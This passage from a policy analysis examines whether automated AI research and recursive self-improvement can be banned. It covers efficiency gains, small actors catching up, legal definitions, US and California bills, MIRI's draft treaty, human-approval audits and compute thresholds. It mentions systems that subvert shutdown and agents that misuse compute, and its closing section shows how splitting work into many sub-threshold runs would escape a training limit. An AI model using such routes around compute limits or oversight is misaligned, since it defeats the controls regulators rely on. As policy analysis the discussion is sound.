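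They attribute most of the difference to two innovations whose value grows with scale. One is the Transformer. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain. The other is the Chinchilla rule of increasing model size and data in equal proportion, which they estimate was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold.

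Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale. The two innovations together give a gain of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, and log 1,300 divided by log 3,360 is 0.88. They therefore find that scale-dependent innovations explain 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. But when they varied the difference between the two trends by a quarter in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the progress. Their total of 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. That might be because they left out data and tokenization, or because the earlier estimate is too high, as another researcher has argued. Their analysis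 stops at 2023 and excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pre-training computation would.

"Small scale" in this paper also means much smaller than what a start-up can afford. The gain of less than a hundredfold applies to runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can finish in a few seconds. In six days, a start-up with 64 chips could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale at which the estimated gain is 3,360-fold. Large developers still gain more from a method like Method B, but a start-up can already train models well above the scale at which such methods become worthwhile.

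### Cheap discoveries that pay off in large models

Barnett's results suggest that small experiments have produced many of the methods now in use, while those of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit goes to people with large clusters. Both can be true, because a method found in a small experiment can be most useful at large scale. The clearest example is the Transformer, the 2017 invention that *If Anyone Builds It* cites as a warning. Its inventors worked at Google, but they trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could now do the same computation in little more than a day. By the extrapolation to 2023, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress on the logarithmic scale.

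The Transformer was already better in small models, so a small experiment would have understated its value but still shown that it was worth pursuing. The Chinchilla rule corrected an earlier recommendation to put more of the computation into model size and less into data. Researchers had made that recommendation partly because their experiments were too small to reveal the mistake. The correction took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the experiments in the Transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse in small models and better in large ones. A research agent that tests changes on small models and discards every one that lowers its score would discard such a method.

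The methods in Barnett's catalogue date from 2024 or earlier, so they show what human researchers can do with modest hardware. Agents have so far mostly found less valuable improvements. The 11 percent speed-up from *autoresearch*, for instance, is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.1. Many such gains can add up, but they overlap. Together, all the changes of this kind that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a tenfold gain over more than a decade.

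Agents also seem to run out of improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with the contributors suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. An agent's early improvements cost less, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run, but it resembles the ByteDance project, in which most of the money went on the last six points.

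Seven academic methods in two leading models show that small actors can advance the frontier by publishing when people do the research. There is no comparable example yet from an agent working alone. That absence gives a permanent ban little protection, because a single discovery on the order of the Transformer would make up for years of minor tuning.

### If a ban made large clusters scarce

In an appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues consider how much a developer who cannot get more chips gains from better algorithms. Economists usually assume that capability (C) equals the quality of the algorithms (A) times the amount of training computation (T), or C = A × T. On that assumption, a developer with a fixed cluster can keep improving indefinitely by finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better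 algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to exploit them.

If A and T are both 10, each formula gives a capability of 100. Suppose an automated laboratory then raises A to 1,000 without buying any chips. The usual formula gives 10,000, but the alternative still gives 100, because T now limits capability. If the alternative is right, supporters of a ban would have less to worry about. Small actors could publish as much as they liked, and their discoveries would not raise capability as long as nobody was allowed to assemble a large cluster.

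Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's results "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong, but experiments on models of 29 million parameters cannot support so strong a claim. They also suggest that methods may have favoured large clusters because the people developing them had large and growing clusters, and so had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Under a lasting limit on computation, researchers might look for and find algorithms that make much better use of small training runs. Barnett makes the same point about scarcity.

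Nobody has tested this, and a test would be hard to arrange. But it means that a ban cannot simply rely on the pattern from 2012 to 2023 continuing. A law that made large clusters unavailable would increase the reward for finding methods that a start-up or a university group could use by itself.

### Whether small developers catch up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines the prospects for a small actor who wants to build a dangerous system. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on computation grows exponentially, with a developer on a small fixed budget. The small developer also improves every year, because chips get cheaper and methods spread, but more slowly than the frontier developer. Whether it catches up depends on how one measures capability.

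The same improvement can narrow the gap between a frontier model and a small developer's model on one measure and widen it on another. As a simplified example, suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. A frontier model that fails one step in 1,000 will complete the task 99.0 percent of the time, and a small developer's model that fails one step in 100 will complete it 90.4 percent of the time. If both error rates fall by 90 percent, the success rates become 99.9 and 99.0 percent, so the gap shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9. But the longest task that each model can complete half the time goes from 693 steps to 6,931 for the frontier model and from 69 to 693 for the small developer's, so the gap on that measure grows tenfold.

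Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score, the small developer eventually catches up. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster than that. Chess illustrates both cases. The best engines may keep improving against one another, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, which is enough for someone who only wants to beat people.

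The danger from superintelligence could depend on its absolute capability or on its capability relative to others. If a system becomes dangerous once it passes a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, small developers will eventually reach that level. If it is dangerous because it can overpower everyone else, including other AI systems and the people who use them for defence, a lasting lead at the frontier protects against latecomers. Supporters of a ban tend to fear a system that could defeat all of humanity, which is a very high but fixed level.

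Eventual convergence is a poor guide to the next ten years. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap may widen before it narrows, and that small developers fall further behind if large ones keep their best methods secret. But they also assume in their model that the frontier keeps moving. A successful ban would slow the large developers, so small ones would gain on them even on measures where they would otherwise never catch up.

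How fast small-scale researchers gained would depend on how quickly algorithms improve at the scale they can afford. The same rate would determine how quickly any legal threshold went out of date. Cunningham and colleagues use rates from Gundlach's work, in which algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. Over ten years, these compound to factors of 58 and more than 9,500. A start-up with 64 chips would still be far behind today's largest developers at the lower rate, but could do a great deal at the higher one.

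Recursive self-improvement could in principle spare a small actor the wait, if each better model found the next improvement so much faster that progress accelerated without any new chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this. They multiply three quantities, and progress feeds on itself if the product is greater than one:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
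- the number of points that better algorithms add to a model's score on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. They use 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one point better.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about one, each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, which is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, but expect the per-point figure to rise as models improve. They describe the whole calculation as very rough.

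The 9 percent figure comes from a company with more than a million H100-equivalents and some of the best models in the world. A small actor has a weaker model and can run far fewer experiments to check its ideas, so its feedback loop is presumably weaker. For now, someone with a few dozen chips is therefore very unlikely to be able to start a runaway process alone.

### The case for leaving open-weight models alone

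Some people who want to stop superintelligence conclude that the law should not target small actors for now. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post, danielms (2026) calls recursive self-improvement the biggest current problem people face from AI and proposes stopping frontier development. danielms considers banning open-weight models unnecessary and thinks it may be counterproductive. danielms discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a financial interest in the conclusion. The argument rests on three claims that readers can check without relying on danielms.

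danielms first claims that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to begin improving themselves. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Agents running on Kimi-K3 improved other, smaller models over 12 hours, which is useful work but does not produce a better Kimi-K3. The claim is about current models, though, and open-weight agents went from nearly useless to useful in the course of a single year.

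The next claim is that developers outside the frontier laboratories could not use these models for recursive self-improvement because training and research take "tons of compute". This is true of training a leading model. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026), who is sceptical of the more extreme fears about AI, describes research as similarly concentrated, with only a few organisations, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, using thousands of agents at once to improve their own work. The team in Dublin had one agent and the ByteDance project had four. But the claim conflicts with Barnett's catalogue when applied to research in general, because more than half of the methods listed there took less computation than eight H100s can supply in a week. The need for computation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a small actor will build a dangerous system, but a much weaker reason to ignore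 what small actors publish.

danielms's own proposal partly deals with that problem. If the law stopped frontier development altogether, no large developer could legally put a hobbyist's discovery to use. If it stopped only automated research, a large developer could.

The last claim is that the laboratories' internal models are far ahead of open-weight ones and that the gap is probably widening. As evidence that it is widening, danielms cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to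 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

More importantly, METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with the makers of open-weight models, who may also have sped up. Other observers do not see the gap widening. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that it is narrowing, and cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years.

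These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a gap can stay the same in months while growing in capability. If the best closed models gain 10 points a year on some test and open-weight models are six months behind, the gap is five points. If progress then doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to ten points. Also, estimates of the lag usually compare models that anyone can use, whereas danielms is talking about models that the laboratories keep to themselves.

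Astral Codex Ten argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models offers some safety. If the large developers learned to control their systems but open-weight models were still dangerous, the closed models' lead would give people six months to see the danger coming and prepare. A ban that stopped the large developers from advancing while others continued would shrink that lead and leave less time to prepare.

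## How to define the forbidden activity

The third premise of the case against a ban is that automated AI research is impossible to define in law or to detect at small scale. Definition comes first, because investigators cannot search for an offence that the law has not described. The definition must also be clear to the people it binds. Someone who could go to prison for leaving an agent running overnight needs to know beforehand whether the run is legal.

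Lawmakers could define the offence by what the AI does, by the purpose of the research, by the capability of the resulting model, or by how little humans are involved. Each definition would ban some harmless projects or miss some worrying ones.

### Five test cases

A graduate student runs an automated hyperparameter search for a spam filter. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as how far the weights move at each step. The student's program tries 200 combinations and keeps the best. It is a few dozen lines of ordinary code and contains no language model.

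A second student asks a coding assistant to write a training program for a small language model. She decides what to change and compares the results herself.

A hobbyist tells an agent to raise the scores of an open-weight model with four billion parameters and leaves it running overnight. Du and colleagues' RSI-Master agents did this kind of work in 12 hours on one H100. A hospital researcher uses similar software to improve a model that classifies scans by whether they show a tumour. A university group has an agent improve models over many rounds to measure whether progress speeds up, and to warn people if it does.

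Most supporters of a ban would presumably want to leave the spam filter, the second student and the hospital alone. The overnight run and the university study are harder cases, because both are clearly automated AI research but neither is close to superintelligence.

### Defining the offence by the act

A law could forbid anyone from letting an AI system propose, run and judge experiments meant to improve an AI system. This definition comes closest to what the ban's supporters fear. It would not cover the second student, because she makes the decisions, but it would cover the hospital, because a tumour classifier is also an AI system.

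It may also cover the spam filter. The search program proposes settings, runs the training and evaluates the score, so the student's legal position depends on whether such a program counts as an AI system. Search programs and AI systems are hard to separate in principle. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who expects automated research to be "essentially a humongous search" through the choices that affect a model. Lawmakers could avoid this problem for now by naming language models in the statute, but the wording would go out of date if researchers built agents on another kind of model.

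The larger problem is that this definition is too narrow. It would not cover people at a large company who did the same research with coding assistants, as long as a person chose each experiment. It would also not cover a company that only adopts a hobbyist's published method, because that company runs no research agents, as discussed in the previous section.

### Defining it by purpose

A law could instead forbid research meant to raise the general capability of AI systems, whoever or whatever does it. This law would not cover the hospital or the spam filter. It would not cover the second student if she is repeating a known exercise, but it would if she is trying to find a better way to train language models, even if she writes every line of code herself.

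Whether the ban covers the hobbyist depends largely on whether the law restricts improving models or developing new methods. An agent that applies known recipes to one small model makes that model more capable but adds nothing to what other people know. The university group raises a different problem, because its purpose is measurement but it has told its agent to make better models. Any improvement the agent finds is equally useful to others, whatever the group's purpose.

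People also cannot always tell what a method will be good for. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation, which a purpose-based rule would probably have allowed. A dishonest start-up could describe almost any project as a customer-service tool. Intent is somewhat easier to prove with research agents than with human researchers, because the user has to write down what the agent should try to achieve. Karpathy's *autoresearch*, for example, keeps those instructions in a plain-text file. But investigators would need to obtain the file, and a hobbyist can delete it.

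### Defining it by the result

If the law bans only models above some level of capability, all five cases are legal. That helps small actors but gives up the chance to act early, which is the point of a precursor-activity ban.

A limit based on capabilities is also hard to obey. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training. A developer might therefore discover that it had broken the law only when it tested the finished model. Whether the model was legal could also depend on the test, as Kimi K3's uneven results on short and long tasks suggest.

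### Defining it by human involvement

The fourth option is to forbid AI research in which people do too little. How much research this would cover depends heavily on the cut-off. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. As of August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the output. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

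A ban on AI research done in collaboration with AI would cover nearly everything Anthropic does, but probably also the student with the coding assistant. A ban only on research led by AI would not cover the student, but it would also leave most of Anthropic's work legal. The hobbyist's overnight run would still be illegal, because the agent leads all of it.

Lawmakers could avoid the scale by requiring a person to approve every experiment. At the pace of *autoresearch*, someone would have to approve an experiment about every five minutes all night, which would make an agent much less useful to a person with one chip. A large company could hire people to approve experiments. Read strictly, the rule would also require the first student to approve each of the 200 settings for a spam filter.

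The table shows whether each definition would cover each case.

| Case | By act | By purpose | By result | By human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search for a spam filter | If a search program counts as AI | No | No | If a person must approve every trial |
| Student with a coding assistant | No | If she seeks a better training method | No | If the line is at collaboration |
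| Agent fine-tuning a small model overnight | Yes | Depends on whether the law is about models or methods | No | Yes |
| Agent improving a medical classifier | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Study of self-improvement | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| *Main gap* | People doing the same research with assistants | General methods that come out of narrow projects | All research before the dangerous model exists | Staff who approve work they don't understand |

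None of the four is satisfactory alone, but a combination does better. Suppose the law banned having an AI agent run the research cycle to find better methods for training general-purpose models. The spam filter, the second student and the hospital would all be legal. The university study would need a licence or an exemption, and a numerical threshold could exempt small projects. The claim that the law cannot define the activity is therefore too strong.

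The hobbyist would still face some uncertainty, because the agent chooses the experiments. The agents in the ByteDance project had a one-sentence goal and spent most of their time on known methods, but one of them also worked out a new fix for a model that kept repeating itself. A person who gives an agent that kind of freedom cannot promise that it will use only known methods. The combined definition would also keep the gaps in both its parts, missing human researchers who use assistants and general methods that turn up in narrow work.

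### Whom the American bills would bind

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. These details come from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. Stan, writing on 29 September, had not seen the bill.

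Read literally, the phrase "models that improve themselves" covers none of the five cases. The hobbyist's agent, for example, improves another model overnight but does not get better at research itself. The literal reading could also exempt a large company that uses one model to build its successor, because the company can say that neither model improved itself. To cover that company, a bill would have to refer to AI systems that improve AI systems, and it would then cover the hobbyist too unless it made an exception.

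The rest of Khanna's plan is clearly about large developers. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disable safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The last offence could apply to a hobbyist who posts a modified model online, but only if small models need authorisation, which the published account does not specify.

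Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who violated or tried to get round the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and organisations would face the "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not public when the two announced the bill on 3 September.

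The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and it covers two kinds of system. The first can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is far beyond anything a small actor could build today. The second matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a much lower standard than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet it. The definition also includes systems that people can "easily" modify to reach that level. Since post-training is cheap, a company that releases an open-weight model might be held responsible for abilities that other people could add to it. By contrast, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a ban on systems that "surpass" human intelligence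 and on systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

For small actors, the bill's temporary pause may matter more than its permanent ban. All "advanced AI development" would stop until a new regulator issued rules, and the same 20-year maximum would apply. Neither document defines the phrase. If it means only frontier training runs, the pause would not affect small actors, but if it includes any attempt to improve a capable model, a hobbyist's overnight run could be a serious crime.

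Other bills in Congress would regulate companies rather than ban an activity. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and a discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act and two rival bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could slow automated research at a large company without anyone having to define automated research.

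On 7 December, California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose transparency requirements on frontier developers and limit the computing resources they can use, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which sounds stricter than a cap.

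A cap on five companies doesn't restrict any small actors, and it still allows the companies to do a lot of self-improvement research. Under a 10 percent cap, OpenAI could have used about 174,000 H100-equivalents for self-improvement at the end of 2025, or 2,700 times the total compute of the start-up with 64 chips.

The companies and the state would still have to agree on which work counts as self-improvement. But a vague definition does much less harm when it applies to five companies that have lawyers, report every month and can ask the regulator about unclear cases. A student or hobbyist who is unsure has to guess or give up the project.

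### Controlled and banned research in MIRI's draft treaty

Article VIII of MIRI's draft is the most detailed attempt to define forbidden research, and it makes no mention of who or what does the work. It restricts research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. That includes:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed
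- ways to train models across many places that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored facilities, or that evade the treaty's limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications is encouraged as long as it doesn't advance general abilities, so the ban doesn't cover the hospital or the spam filter. The second item could apply directly to online collectives, which may need new methods of distributed training to build larger models.

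Under the treaty, a Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing "banned" research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The treaty binds states, but their duty to prevent banned research means the ban would apply to every professor and hobbyist in their territory.

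The article doesn't specify which research belongs in which class. The division would draw that boundary, answer researchers' questions about it and move it as circumstances change. This is a sensible way to deal with a fast-moving field, but nobody can tell from the treaty alone whether a given experiment would have to be reported or would be punishable by prison.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" seem to protect most small-scale work. The 11 percent speed-up that Karpathy's agent found, for example, is not dramatic. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the article that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including work on post-training. In support, they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and modest improvements contribute to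 that trend alongside breakthroughs. Some of the progress the treaty is meant to stop would therefore continue if it allowed every modest improvement, but a ban on all of them would cover the second student if she found a better setting for her language model.

The overnight run is still a borderline case, because the hobbyist's agent is training a model, which the treaty regulates separately, by size. Scher and colleagues were less concerned about people running an existing model as a research agent. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence in this way, and warned that controls on this use would be more invasive. Agents have improved much since then, so a treaty drafted today would have to address it.

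The draft also includes a way to limit the damage if the definition fails. Training runs above a certain size could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. A large developer could then not use an unapproved method in such a run, whether it came from a hobbyist or anyone else, and whatever the purpose of the research. This addresses the worst gap in a definition based on the act, and it requires inspecting a limited number of large training runs rather than everyone's research. It depends on inspectors recognising unapproved techniques, which should be easier with a new network design than with a subtle change to the training data.

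### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. According to the study's abstract, 20 of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, working from one of the study's charts, instead count 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk.

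They were divided on whether governments should set red lines (limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments). A forecasting researcher described the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. A threshold score on a particular benchmark is easy to check, but it can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the actual worry but is very hard to measure.

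One former employee of a frontier company said that a line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would do nothing when people needed it. An employee at a frontier company thought that AI might automate research without much happening, which would make a fixed line look silly in hindsight. Another former employee made a case for crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" because everyone can see what they require.

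Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, takes this approach. It would have the government track AI's ability to develop AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A loose definition is acceptable for reporting rules because people whose harmless projects are included face some paperwork rather than prison.

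These are the views of a small and self-selected group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, and most declined or didn't reply. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed some minds. But the definition problem the participants described does not depend on their number, and it comes up repeatedly in the five test cases.

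### Requiring human approval instead

Bodkin and colleagues recount that in 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless a person explicitly approved the step and took part in it. Such a rule would regulate automated research without forbidding it. In theory, small actors such as hobbyists could easily comply, since they can approve their agents' work themselves.

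Approval can mean almost anything. It might mean typing one sentence and pressing a key, or stepping in every few days, as a person did in Zhang's Tokyo project. Anthropic's category of work that Claude leads includes human approval of the output, so the company could argue that it already complies.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) concede in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. Their recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts and are for frontier developers. By the time AI automates most of their research, these companies should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. A company reaches that point when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and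 researchers. Managers at a large company could at least estimate this. The test makes no sense for one person with a graphics card, who has no staff to lay off and may rely on AI for most of the research from the start.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and propose a test of understanding. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. They would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything.

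This requirement would make the approval rule hard to satisfy by just hiring people to press a button. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for large laboratories with auditors on site. A university could do something similar, because professors already question students about their experiments and could also ask about the ones an agent ran. A hobbyist has no supervisor or colleagues to ask such questions, and sending an auditor to everyone who leaves an agent running overnight would cost far more than most of the runs.

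## Compute thresholds and who falls below them

If auditors cannot inspect everyone who runs an AI agent, the law can exempt anyone who uses less than a set amount of computing power. The most detailed treaty drafts take this approach, as do the main American and European laws on advanced AI. A compute threshold spares most students and hobbyists from having to guess whether a training run is legal, but it also leaves them free to do research that could make the threshold obsolete.

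Computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, but it can be measured. A developer can calculate the FLOP for a planned run before starting, and an inspector can check that estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, because a number is harder to dispute than a description. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the same draft treaty, adds that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that the hardware for training AI comes from very few companies.

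### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A lower ceiling of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using open-weight models already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

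To get approval, the developer would have to submit all the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs costing about $10,000 or more would need this approval, assuming the chip rental rate of $3.49 an hour that the ByteDance team used.

The 10²⁴ limit is a cautious guess, at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly because algorithms may improve.

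The draft would also require any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a declared facility, where officials could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have very fast connections to one another, or work together on the same job.

The hardware limit supports the training limits by making an illegal run slow. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit precision, and roughly twice as many in 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent of the chip's maximum, which brings the rate back to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, sixteen chips would perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

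These assumptions favour the person training the model. At the slower rate used earlier for Pluralis-8B, the same chips would need 18 days and five years respectively. Even on MIRI's assumptions, two years is a long time to keep an illegal project going with hardware that will soon be out of date. The draft is weaker on post-training, because 16 undeclared H100s could reach the 10²³ ceiling in 73 days.

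A lower hardware limit would close some of this gap, and Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents. They chose 16 partly because small clusters are hard to find. They think authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The 16-chip limit therefore already covers many clusters that a government might never find.

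### Where the five actors fall

Hobbyists fall below every limit. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At MIRI's assumed rate, one H100 would take 117 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so most home computers would take between one and just over three years.

The effect on a professor depends on whose cluster they use. MIRI describes the limit, 16 H100s, as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, so a department could probably keep its own. Stanford's Marlowe, with 248 H100s, would become a monitored site. A research group there could still do a small training run without approval, but officials could check what the chips were doing, using methods such as cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors. For clusters only slightly above the limit, Scher and colleagues suggest moving the chips to a larger data centre and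 letting the owners connect remotely.

The start-up's 64 rented chips are also over the limit. They are probably already in a cloud company's data centre, so that company would have to declare them. The start-up would need approval for any run that used all its chips for more than about two days, and could reach the threshold for the outright ban in six months.

The draft is hardest on online collectives. Training Pluralis-8B took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and would have needed approval. Even if each of its 330 contributor nodes had only a tenth of an H100's capacity, together they would amount to 33 H100-equivalents working on one job. The organisers could not put the nodes in a declared facility, because they belong to people in many different places. On paper, the hardware rule would therefore ban most projects of this size, though each member would own a legal amount of hardware.

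The large company that publishes its weights could no longer train new frontier models, so the other four would have only the open-weight models that already existed.

### Many small experiments

A training limit restricts the size of one run, but a research agent works in many runs. The table shows the estimated total computation for four of the projects described earlier, assuming every chip was an H100 working at MIRI's rate.

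| Project | Chip-hours | Total FLOP | Share of 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RSI-Master run | 12 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4% |
| Karpathy's 700 experiments | 58 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Ten weeks of image-recognition research in Dublin | 2,400 | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 86% |
| ByteDance's Athanor | about 3,070 | 1.1 × 10²² | 110% |

For Karpathy's experiments, the calculation is 700 runs × 300 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single five-minute run comes to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and would have to be about 34,000 times as large to need approval. Each idea the Dublin agent tested took, on average, less than 1 percent of the limit. These totals are probably too high, because small models seldom keep a chip half busy and some of the chips may have been slower than an H100. At the slower Pluralis rate, all four projects would be well below 10²² in total.

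Only Athanor might exceed the limit, and only if officials added its experiments together. The draft gives them some basis for this, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". An official could describe Karpathy's 700 experiments as one such search. A developer could answer that an agent which rewrites the code and changes the data between runs is not doing a hyperparameter search, and that each run produces a separate model. The definition also doesn't specify whether to add together the compute from several rounds of training on the same model.

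The difference matters most for the start-up. If it kept 64 H100s busy for a year, it would use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the amount that would be illegal in a single run. But it could divide this into 250 runs of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, each lasting about a day and a half, and none would need approval. For more than half of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, the published experiments used no more than a quarter of the compute in one of these runs. The limit also applies only to training, so it excludes the compute the agent uses to read results and write code.

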